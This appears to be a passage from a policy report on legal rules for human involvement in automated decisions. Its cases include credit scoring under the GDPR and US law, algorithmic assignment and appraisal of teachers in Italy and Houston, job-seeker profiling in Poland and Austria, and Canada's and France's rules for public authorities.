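The German government proposed a law in early 2024 that would have authorised scoring under Article 22 while banning the use of some kinds of data, including home addresses and information from social networks. The governing coalition collapsed that November and the bill lapsed. Meanwhile, consumers began to sue for damages. Some German courts have ruled in their favour, while others have dismissed claims because the consumer could not show that a lender had relied strongly on the score. This is hard for consumers to prove because the lender has the records.

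### A €10 phone contract and the right to an explanation

The right to contest a score is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the score was produced. This was the problem in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as unable to afford it.

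The agency told her little beyond the fact that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Oddly, the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had neither given her meaningful information nor justified withholding it. The agency still gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so on the ground that she had already received enough information, and she went to court again.

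The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give her the data it held on her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

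The CJEU instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The agency must give this explanation even if its model is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

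That kind of explanation is short for the 24-year-old on the scorecard, who earns €30,000, has missed no payments and scores 192. If she were 26, or earned more than €40,000, she would score 212 and the bank would accept her without further checks. With one missed payment, she would score 140 and the bank would refuse her outright. She can check those facts against her own life without knowing about logarithms.

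She still has to trust that the explanation is true, and the Austrian case shows why she might doubt it. The agency had told the woman in that case about a favourable result, yet she was refused. The CJEU held that the agency would have to explain any difference between that result and the one behind the refusal. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

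This is better than letting a company decide what it may keep secret, but it is slow. The woman won her first judgment in 2019, and the ruling from Luxembourg came in 2025, when the phone contract can hardly have mattered any more. An employee at the phone company with the authority to approve the contract would have been more useful to someone in her position.

### American law: reasons, but no person

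In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, normally within 30 days. The lender can't just state that she failed to reach the required score. But software may make the whole decision, and the Act gives her no right to have a person reconsider it.

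The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to identify the reasons for a refusal based on a credit scoring system. One method compares the applicant's points for each feature with the average for all applicants and selects the features where she falls furthest below it. Another uses the average for applicants who only just passed. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone.

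Take an applicant of 24 who earns €30,000 and has missed a payment, so that she scores 140. If the bank's 9,000 past borrowers stand in for all applicants, the first method gives these results:

| Feature | Her points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −40 | +5 | 45 |
| Age | −20 | +1 | 21 |
| Yearly income | 0 | +3 | 3 |

The bank would name the missed payment first and her age second, while income barely matters. Regulation B allows a statistically sound scorecard to count age if it does not penalise people aged 62 or over.

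Reasons of this kind differ from the explanation that the CJEU suggested, which shows what changes in the applicant's data would have led to a different result. If she had been 30 with the same missed payment, she would have scored 160, and the bank refuses everyone below 180. Her age is therefore a true reason for her low score, but changing it alone would not have changed the result. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 192 and her file would have gone to a loan officer. The CJEU's kind of explanation is more useful to applicants who want to know what to dispute or improve, while the other kind explains more fully why the score is low.

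Lenders can't read either answer off a table when they use a machine-learned model, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. They can estimate how much each feature contributes, for instance with a method from game theory that adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Different methods can put different reasons at the top of the list.

The American approach still has advantages. The duty applies whether or not a decision was solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a clerk, and it covers ordinary refusals as they happen. A European applicant has to request this explanation and is entitled to it only if Article 22 applies. But an American applicant with unusual circumstances, such as a payment she missed while in hospital, may get a precise reason and find nobody who is obliged to listen to her.

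### When a person's involvement counts

Well before the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's data protection authorities addressed token human involvement in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines warn organisations against inventing a human role to escape Article 22. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely passes on the software's results does not count as human involvement.

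These criteria concern the reviewer, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns how heavily the lender relies on the score, so the two can give different results. The careful officer who reads every file and refuses 98% of low scorers meets the regulators' criteria, yet the agency's score may still be a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. An officer who reverses every fifth refusal on a whim acts with considerable independence from the score but does not carry out a meaningful review.

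In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to make the standard more practical by opening a consultation on guidance on meaningful human intervention for organisations. The guidance covers the people involved, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. At a bank, the part about people would include training loan officers and not pressuring them to agree with the score. Design would include whether the officer sees the score before the file, and process would include how late the officer gets involved and how much time is left. Governance means that someone above the officer checks whether these measures work.

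This is an improvement on asking whether a person was present, but a bank could satisfy most of it with paperwork alone. A direct test would be to put files with deliberately wrong scores in the officers' queue and count how many they catch. Officers who agree with 98% of genuine scores are still reviewing them if they catch most of the planted errors, but not if they agree with the wrong scores just as often.

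### A right to a human for borrowers

For consumer loans, the EU has since passed a rule that avoids the argument over "solely". Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer also took part. She can give her own view, ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision, and demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. A lender that refuses her after an automated assessment must tell her about these rights.

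Member states had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, a year after the deadline for writing them into national law, so it is too early to know how many borrowers will ask for a review or how often lenders will change their decisions. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not mortgages, which have their own directive. It does not give job applicants a similar right to a review.

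The duty falls on the lender, which can grant the loan. This partly addresses the problem exposed by the SCHUFA case, in which one company calculated the score and another decided on the loan. But the borrower has a right only to a review, not to a final decision by a human. If the bank buys its score from an agency, the employee who reviews the case may know no more than the borrower about how it was calculated.

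### Attempts to loosen the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, now allows organisations to fully automate most decisions by default. They must inform people and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

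The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. Britain's test of human involvement has therefore become more explicit, but failing it now has fewer consequences. The employer whose manager rejects every red-marked candidate without reading their applications is still making solely automated decisions, but it no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data.

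This has some merit, because an employer that can automate openly has less reason to pay someone to click "reject" and could spend the money on proper reviews for candidates who ask. But it relies on candidates asking, and the ICO's findings on vague privacy notices suggest that many won't know there is anything to contest.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Article 22 would begin by listing the situations in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of with a right not to be subject to them. The three situations would stay, but an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

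In their guidelines, regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so an organisation can't rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. They accept that an employer with an exceptionally large number of applications may need software to sift them. A bank with a few hundred loan applications a month would find that harder to argue. Under the proposal, having a loan officer available would no longer count against the bank. According to the proposed preamble, organisations should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective options, but only among automated ones.

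National governments at first seemed to reject the idea. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), noting that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone.

The relief may have been premature. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later draft from June, again describes Article 22 in its preamble as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, a description the Commission's version had avoided. But it also appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts, including the statement that a human's ability to take the decision doesn't prevent the organisation from automating it. If that wording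 survives, the rule would look much as it does now but be easier for banks and employers to satisfy.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The disputes that made the news concerned cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. White's summary for privacy professionals, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. Negotiations on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until an agreed text takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, as interpreted in the SCHUFA ruling.

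## Teachers assigned and graded by algorithm in Italy and Houston

It took litigation for public school teachers in Italy and Houston to learn why software had treated them as it did. Italy's education ministry had let software choose teachers' posts, and Houston's school district had used a company's scores when deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers might expect to get an explanation more easily than a borrower who contests a credit score, since their employer knows them and many have a union, while the borrower usually faces a company that knows little about her.

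### Posts hundreds of kilometres from home

Italy's 2015 school reform, Law 107, authorised the ministry to give permanent jobs to teachers on its waiting lists. Each applicant ranked all the country's provinces by preference, and the law required the ministry to follow that ranking when assigning posts. An outside firm's software matched teachers to posts. Unions protested that an algorithm was forcing thousands of families to leave their regions. Voltattorni reports in *L'algoritmo-lotteria che sceglie i prof* that the ministry replied that it had run several simulations and there was no error.

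One group of upper secondary teachers got posts in lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, people with fewer points got the jobs close to home that these teachers had wanted. Their case led to *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), the first of two important rulings by the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court.

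The way the ministry organised the hiring may explain part of this. It first filled existing vacancies (phase B) and then created extra posts (phase C). For example, two teachers might want to work in Bari, one with 90 points and one with 60. Phase B has no vacancy there, so the software sends the teacher with 90 points to Milan. Phase C then opens five posts in Bari, and the teacher with 60 points gets one. Software that followed the phases correctly could still give a lower-ranked teacher the better placement. A programming error could do the same, and the teachers could not tell which had happened.

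Officials could correct the results, but did so only after a court intervened. In August 2017 the Council of State ordered the ministry to consider more than the computer's output and offer these teachers suitable local posts according to their ranking. The ministry issued the corrected assignments a year later.

### A union obtains the source code

In 2016 the ministry used software again to transfer teachers across the country, including many it had just hired. The ministry and unions had set the order of the transfers in a collective agreement, and the company HPE Services wrote the program. The teachers' union federation Gilda-Unams asked to see the algorithm. It received a description in plain Italian, written by HPE, but the ministry refused to release the source code, arguing that code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it.

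The regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio (2017), ruled for the union. The judges accepted that the description helped ordinary people understand how the program worked. But it came from an interested party, and only the code could show whether the programmers had made mistakes. The union could use the code only to protect its members' rights.

A description can also hide a choice that the programmers made. The 2016 agreement did not say clearly whether a teacher's points counted for more than the order of her preferences. Suppose Bari, Lecce and Milan have one post each:

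| Teacher | Points | First choice | Second choice | Post if points come first | Post if first choices come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | Bari | Lecce | Bari | Bari |
| Bruno | 80 | Bari | Lecce | Lecce | Milan |
| Carla | 60 | Lecce | Bari | Milan | Lecce |

Under the second reading, Carla gets Lecce ahead of Bruno because she listed it first, although he has 20 more points. A labour court later held that points should take priority (Tribunale di Bari, *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria*, 2023).

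Gilda hired four engineers to examine the code. According to a union statement in Molise Tabloid, they found that the program used two languages, one of them the decades-old COBOL, was needlessly long, and had some lines missing. The ministry had not supplied the format of the database or explained who prepared the input data, so the engineers could not check the program fully. The union took their report as confirmation that the algorithm had caused the wrong transfers. The report does show careless work, but without the missing material nobody could trace why the program sent a particular teacher to a particular place.

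### The Council of State's three principles

In decision 2270, Italy's Council of State treated the software itself as an administrative act. The authority must therefore disclose who made the software, how they made it, what priorities it applies and which data it uses. The authority must also translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can read. A court must be able to review everything from how the data are entered to whether the rule is reasonable.

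The judges thought it was good administration to sort large numbers of applications by fixed rules without human intervention, since this saves time and excludes careless or dishonest officials. They thought people should exercise their judgment beforehand, when they design the rule.

The second ruling, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), concerned the 2016 transfers and drew three principles from European law, mainly the GDPR. The first is that the algorithm must be knowable. People have a right to know that an automated process affects them and to receive understandable information about its logic. A supplier can't invoke confidentiality, because by providing software for official decisions it accepts the transparency they require.

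Under the second principle, the algorithm must not decide alone, and the process must include a person who can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The third forbids discrimination, even by an algorithm that meets the first two. The authority must use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects based on, for example, ethnic origin, health or trade union membership.

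The second principle seems stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the judges relied. As *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico* points out, Article 22 has an exception for automation that national law authorises. The ruling also repeats the earlier praise for software that leads directly to a final decision. These passages are consistent if an official must be able to step in but need not approve every transfer. That is less than a human final say, though it requires someone who understands the software well enough to notice a mistake.

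The ministry lost on the first principle because it had assumed that whatever the program did was lawful, without demonstrating this or explaining how the program had allocated the posts. In decision 8472 this opacity was enough for the ministry to lose, although in decision 2270 the judges had also seen results that appeared to break the law. Between the two rulings, TAR Lazio explained in *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019) that without reasons, neither the person affected nor the judge can follow how the authority reached its decision.

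### When the rule is the problem

Italy's 2023 public procurement code adopts the three principles for automated decisions about public contracts. Labour courts have also applied them in cases brought by individual teachers. In the Bari case, a teacher had asked for posts in Calabria, but the ministry placed him in Puglia. In May 2023, almost seven years after the transfer, the Tribunale di Bari held that the ministry had to prove that its software followed lawful criteria, and ordered it to give him a post in Calabria.

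Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, has been less generous. Serra (2024), in *Sui trasferimenti dei docenti della scuola pubblica*, describes a teacher who asked for a post in Sicily but was assigned to Tuscany. She objected that the collective agreement favoured teachers who had qualified in a 2012 competition, even over colleagues with more points. The court upheld the agreement because negotiators may balance competing interests unless they break the law, treat people unequally without justification or act in a plainly unreasonable way. It also held that a teacher who sues must first identify the rule the ministry broke, the harm to her, and the people or group who benefited. The ministry must then prove that it did nothing wrong. A teacher who cannot see the other applicants' data may struggle to meet the initial requirements.

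Her complaint was about a rule that people had negotiated, and software that worked perfectly would still have applied it. A later dispute over temporary posts is also about a rule. According to Serra (2026), an appeal court asked the Court of Cassation in October 2025 whether teachers give up any school they leave off their online application. If so, a teacher could lose her place in later rounds because the only vacancy when her turn came was at a school she hadn't listed. The ministry has since drafted an order that would let such teachers take part in later rounds, and its advisory council welcomed the change as a remedy for unfair treatment (CSPI, 2025). The new rule would help every teacher in this position, not just one who obtained an override.

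### How Houston graded its teachers

Houston's school district began moving to a "data driven" appraisal system in 2010. It bought scores from the software company SAS, whose EVAAS model estimates a teacher's "value added", or effect on pupils' progress in standardised tests. EVAAS was the most widely used model of its kind in the country, according to Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*.

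The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas gives the fullest account of how the Houston school district used the EVAAS model. In outline, EVAAS compares the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, and uses the resulting index to place the teacher in one of five groups.

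Suppose the scores of a teacher's pupils grew by 3.02 points less than the state average, with a standard error of 1.5. Her index would be −2.01 (−3.02 ÷ 1.5), which would put her in the lowest group, "well below". A shortfall of 2.98 would give an index of −1.99 and put her one group higher. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between two such results. If she had fewer pupils, the estimate would be less certain. With a standard error of 4, the same 3.02-point shortfall would give an index of about −0.75, which counts as "no detectable difference". A very low index is therefore fairly strong evidence that a teacher is below average, but she may not be far below it.

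Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged head teachers partly on whether it met the target. The teachers also claimed that supervisors had to make their ratings of classroom practice match the EVAAS scores. The district denied this, and the judge did not decide the question.

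Over three school years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left. The district kept the rest, far more than its target allowed, so people did not follow the scores mechanically. But a head teacher might keep someone because a replacement was hard to find, without knowing whether the score was right.

### A hearing without the evidence

SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce them either. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It said that changing one teacher's information meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's results.

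The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with over 6,100 members, sued in 2014 together with individual teachers, arguing that the secrecy denied them due process. In May 2017 the judge, Stephen Smith, refused the district's request to dismiss this claim without a trial. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine retested because the samples no longer existed. He concluded that teachers likewise needed a chance to check their scores for themselves.

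The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge agreed, but said that protecting the secrets did not justify violating employees' rights, and that the proper remedy was to abandon the policy without disclosing the secrets.

The teachers' other claims failed, including the claim that EVAAS was so poor a measure that using it was irrational. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were related to teachers' effect on test results. A district could therefore dismiss teachers over a crude score, provided the teachers could check the calculation.

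The two sides settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the local union's national parent, AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to make recommendations on appraisals. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

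### Disclosure, checking and a person in charge

Houston's school trustees already had the final say over dismissing teachers. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative to a hearing, question witnesses and address the trustees before they decided. But the hearing was of little use because nobody there could establish whether the teacher's score was correct. The judge also doubted that a hearing officer would feel free to disregard a score that the district used to define ineffective teachers.

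The Council of State required disclosure and a person able to correct the result, but Gilda's experience suggests that even the source code may not be enough to verify an outcome. Each transfer depended on the other applicants' points and preferences, just as each EVAAS score depended on other teachers' data. A full check would need all those records, which an independent expert could examine in confidence. The Italian approach is also stronger because judges there can ask whether the rule itself is reasonable, whereas Houston's teachers lost on nearly the same point.

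Both unions did things that a single teacher would have found difficult. In Houston, the union's president used district documents to identify twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All twelve had resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings, so no hearing had tested their scores. The union could present their cases as a pattern, alongside the district's targets, and ask the court to stop the policy before more people lost their jobs. It could also pay for experts, which helps with the problem Citron identified, that investigating a system costs more than any one person's claim is worth.

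In Rome, the union's national coordinator also sued in his own name. The judges recognised that people affected by the software had an interest in seeing the code, though few teachers could have hired four engineers to read it.

Neither union gained the power to override a result. Houston's new panel could only make recommendations, which amounts to consultation at most. Houston Landing's *HISD teachers union sues district over new educator evaluation system* reports that the union later sued again, claiming the district had adopted another evaluation system without the consultation state law requires. Italian unions had more influence over the rules, because they negotiated the agreement the software applied. But they represented both the teachers the order of transfers favoured and those it sent far away.

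### What this means for promotion

The Italian software moved teachers between posts, and Houston's scores helped decide who kept a job, so neither case shows how well an algorithm chooses whom to promote. The SHRM and OECD surveys described earlier don't show this either, because their adoption figures don't measure how often a promotion panel departs from a ranking or whether the people it promotes do well. An employer also can't observe how the runner-up would have done in the job.

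American law may also protect candidates for promotion less than employees who could lose their jobs. The Houston ruling depended on the teachers' right to keep their jobs under their contracts. The judge discussed a Tennessee case in which the court held that teachers had no protected interest in a performance bonus. A public employee who misses a promotion would probably face the same objection, because she keeps her present job and had only hoped for the new one. In Italy, the Council of State's principles also cover discretionary public decisions, so a ministry that used software to choose head teachers would have to explain the ranking and have someone able to correct it.

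## Job-seeker profiling in Poland and Austria, and Canada's rule for officials

Poland and Austria each built a system that scored unemployed people and let staff change the result. Both systems sorted people into groups that affected which courses, work placements or subsidised jobs the employment service would offer them, but neither picked anyone for a job. Polish job centres used profiling for five years, long enough to show how often clerks changed the result. The Austrian system never got past a pilot, but a regulator and two courts disagreed for five years about whether the adviser or the algorithm would really have made the decision. Canada instead has a general rule that grades automated systems by how much they could affect people and requires a person to make the final decision only in the upper grades.

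### Poland's three profiles

Poland introduced profiling in 2014 by amending its employment law. A clerk at the job centre interviewed each unemployed person, reading questions from a screen and entering the answers. The 24 questions measured how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter or return to it, according to the Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people*. The human rights publication GISWatch reports that the system also used demographic information and gave each entry between 0 and 8 points. It then used these points to assign the person to one of three profiles.

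Clerks could enter only the answers the software offered. For example, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, published by a Berlin research institute. Someone who was caring for a sick parent and also had no bus to the nearest town had to choose between them. HIIG also gives the share of unemployed people in each profile:

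| Profile | Share | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | people ready to work | mainly job offers, with a few extras such as careers advice |
| II | 65% | people who needed some support | nearly everything, including training, work placements and subsidised jobs |
| III | 33% | people far from the labour market | special programmes, social employment and schemes run by contractors |

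A woman in profile III who wanted an ordinary training course could not get one from the job centre, and the programmes meant for her did not run everywhere. People often did not know what the profile was or what its consequences would be. HIIG adds that the rules made a profile difficult to change later, and that many profiles in effect blocked some kinds of help.

### Fewer than one change in a hundred

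The clerk could change the profile the computer had calculated. Early statistics showed that clerks did this in just under 1% of cases, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail. They also feared what their supervisors would do if someone later questioned the change.

Neither of the clerks' reasons for changing so few profiles concerns the tool's accuracy, although a very accurate tool would need few corrections. If the tool put 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed 1% of profiles could have corrected at most one mistake in five.

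Clerks' fear of their supervisors is probably harder to fix than their lack of time. A clerk who changed a profile had to defend her own judgment, and any benefit went to the client. If she accepted a wrong profile, she could blame the computer. Green warns in a study of government policies that officials may take the blame for an algorithm they cannot properly oversee. In Poland, the risk of blame seems to have discouraged officials from overseeing the algorithm at all.

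Clerks also had little information they could use to challenge a profile. Polish law set out three profiles and listed the services for each but, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out, did not explain how the tool worked. A clerk might know from the interview that a man in profile III needed only a forklift licence to find work, but would have had difficulty showing where the calculation had gone wrong.

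The 1% figure may understate how much people influenced the results. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied with local office culture. In many places staff effectively left the decision to the computer, in others they treated its result as one part of a wider diagnosis, and sometimes they adjusted the decision to what the unemployed person expected. Since the clerk entered the answers, she could steer someone towards profile II before the computer calculated the profile, and the override statistics would not show it. This may have helped some people, but it depended on which clerk they got. The steering also made the tool look more neutral than it was. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the Polish system, notes that administrative tools like this often escape attention because they look merely technical.

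Clerks' overrides had changed the outcome for fewer than one person in a hundred when a legal challenge led Poland to end profiling altogether. The Commissioner for Human Rights brought the case before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that the constitution required a statute, not a minister's regulation, to determine which personal data job centres used for profiling. Parliament could have passed one, but the government gave up on profiling instead, and it ended in 2019.

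### Austria's estimate of a person's chances

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing its own profiling system, the labour market opportunities assistance system (AMAS), in 2016. It started a pilot in late 2018 and planned to make advisers throughout the country use the system from January 2021. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, connect the project with a wider hope that automation will make public administration more efficient and objective.

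*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the data that AMAS used: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. AMAS estimated from these data how likely someone was to work a certain number of days within a certain period. People with at least a 66% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months went into the "high" group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in two years went into the "low" group, and everyone else was "medium".

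The formula resembled the bank's scorecard, with small decimals in place of points. In an example that the developers published in 2018, a young Austrian man with the baseline value for every other feature scored 0.10. The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), which gave him a 52% chance of enough work in the short term. The formula subtracted 0.14 for a woman, another 0.15 if she had care duties, and 0.70 for anyone aged 50 or over. It subtracted nothing for a man's care duties. With an otherwise identical record, a young woman had a 49% chance, a young woman with care duties 45%, and a man of 50 35%.

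AMS replied to critics that the model described disadvantages that already existed in the labour market. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but AMS also meant to use it to allocate help. AMS planned to give most support to the medium group, so a woman whom the deduction moved from high to medium would have gained, while one who dropped from medium to low could have lost the most expensive courses. The loss would have been limited, since the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

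The adviser sometimes had good reasons to depart from the estimate. AMAS took no account of motivation, debts, addiction or housing. The highest of its three education levels was a school-leaving certificate, so a newly qualified engineer counted the same as someone who had just earned that certificate. Under AMS's guidelines, the adviser would discuss the result with the job seeker, decide on the group and the support, and record any disagreement.

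### Whether the adviser really decided

The Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, with effect from January 2021 unless AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. It objected that the law governing AMS described only general tasks and did not authorise profiling, and that AMAS broke Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. The authority accepted that the guidelines gave advisers the last word, but considered them non-binding, which meant that nobody could check compliance from outside. Because consultations were getting shorter, it could not rule out that advisers would routinely adopt the score.

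AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions with no human intervention. The court found that the guidelines bound AMS staff and clearly left the decision to the adviser. If advisers copied the score anyway, AMS would be failing to enforce its own rules, which the court treated as a separate matter.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the lower court's judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed that the employment law gave AMS a sufficient basis for processing the data in general. But the adviser's final say could not settle the question under Article 22, because the bank also had the final say in the SCHUFA case. Training and instructions might show that the score was not the only basis for assigning a person to a group, but it could still be the decisive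 one. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had never established what else advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it. Whether the score was decisive mattered because the employment law contained no clause authorising an automated decision.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS a second time, and this time it made findings about how advisers worked. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers always interviewed the person first and had to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. They could read an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections. AMS also monitored how often advisers changed results, so that it could step in if some were accepting every result.

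That last measure addresses the Polish problem directly, because an adviser who never disagreed would have attracted attention. Austrian advisers also had more information than Polish clerks seem to have had. Still, it is hard to know whether the Austrian arrangements would have worked under the pressure of a compulsory national system. The court found no indications that advisers would treat the score as decisive. PPC Land's account of its reasoning cites guidelines, training and controls, but doesn't give a count of how often advisers in the pilot disagreed with the score. Polish clerks had formal authority too, and only figures from actual use showed how rarely they exercised it.

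AMAS is unlikely to produce such figures now. The ban also covered storing the data, so AMS deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said this destroyed nearly all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million. In VOL.AT's news report on the ruling, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf says that AMS will not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) from Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions.

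### Canada's four levels

Before a system goes into use, Canada's federal government tries to settle whether a person must make the final decision. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, but not private employers or banks. An earlier edition (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) gives 1 April 2019 as the date the directive took effect and 1 April 2020 as the deadline for compliance.

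A department first checks whether the directive applies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers partial as well as full automation, so adding an official after the software does not exempt a department. The guide's examples include assessing applications for benefits and appointing people to public service posts. A tool that helped officials choose among job candidates could therefore fall under the directive.

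Next, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions measure risk, such as how seriously the decision affects people and how sensitive the data are. Others ask what the department has done to reduce the risk, for instance by testing the data for bias or consulting experts. The answers produce a score, and the score as a share of the maximum determines the level:

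| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | little or none, brief and reversible | software or a person |
| II | 26–50% | moderate, short-term, probably reversible | software or a person |
| III | 51–75% | high, lasting, hard to reverse | a person |
| IV | 76–100% | very high, irreversible | a person |

The level also determines other duties, such as having qualified experts review the system from level II upwards. At every level, the department must publish the assessment and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

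A department can lower a system's risk level by taking precautions. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, it may take 15% off the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 108 out of 200 (54%) is at level III, where an official must make each final decision. The deduction lowers the score to about 92 (46%), which is level II, where the software may decide alone.

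This is defensible if the precautions protect people better than a hurried official would. Testing a benefits model for bias before launch might prevent thousands of errors, and the Polish figures do not suggest that a clerk at the end of the process would have caught many of them. The weakness is that the department answers the questions itself, and a few more points for precautions can free it from having to use human decision-makers. Expert review is a partial check. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends publishing the reviews and says this can help departments comply with the directive.

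At levels III and IV, the directive requires points at which people intervene, a human final decision and training for staff. It sets no minimum time per case and no test of whether officials notice mistakes, so it could still produce something like the Polish job centre. A clerk who approved 99 profiles out of 100 because she had no time to think would still formally have made the final decision.

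The government has revised the directive several times, including after its third review in 2023. The latest revision, dated 24 June 2025, followed a fourth review that drew on comments from experts inside and outside the government, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. There appears to be no published audit of whether officials at the upper levels decide independently, or any count of how often they reject a recommendation. Better public evidence on this point is available for Poland's abandoned system.

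### France's exception for public authorities

French law gives public authorities more freedom than companies to automate decisions. Barot (2024) explains in *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* that France's data protection act requires human intervention in decisions with significant effects on a person, but makes an exception for individual administrative decisions. A public agency may let software decide alone if it tells the people affected, avoids sensitive data and understands the software well enough to explain the result in detail. A person must take part in deciding any appeal to the agency. France's Constitutional Council accepted the exception in 2018, but added that an agency may not rely solely on software that can revise its own rules without the agency's control.

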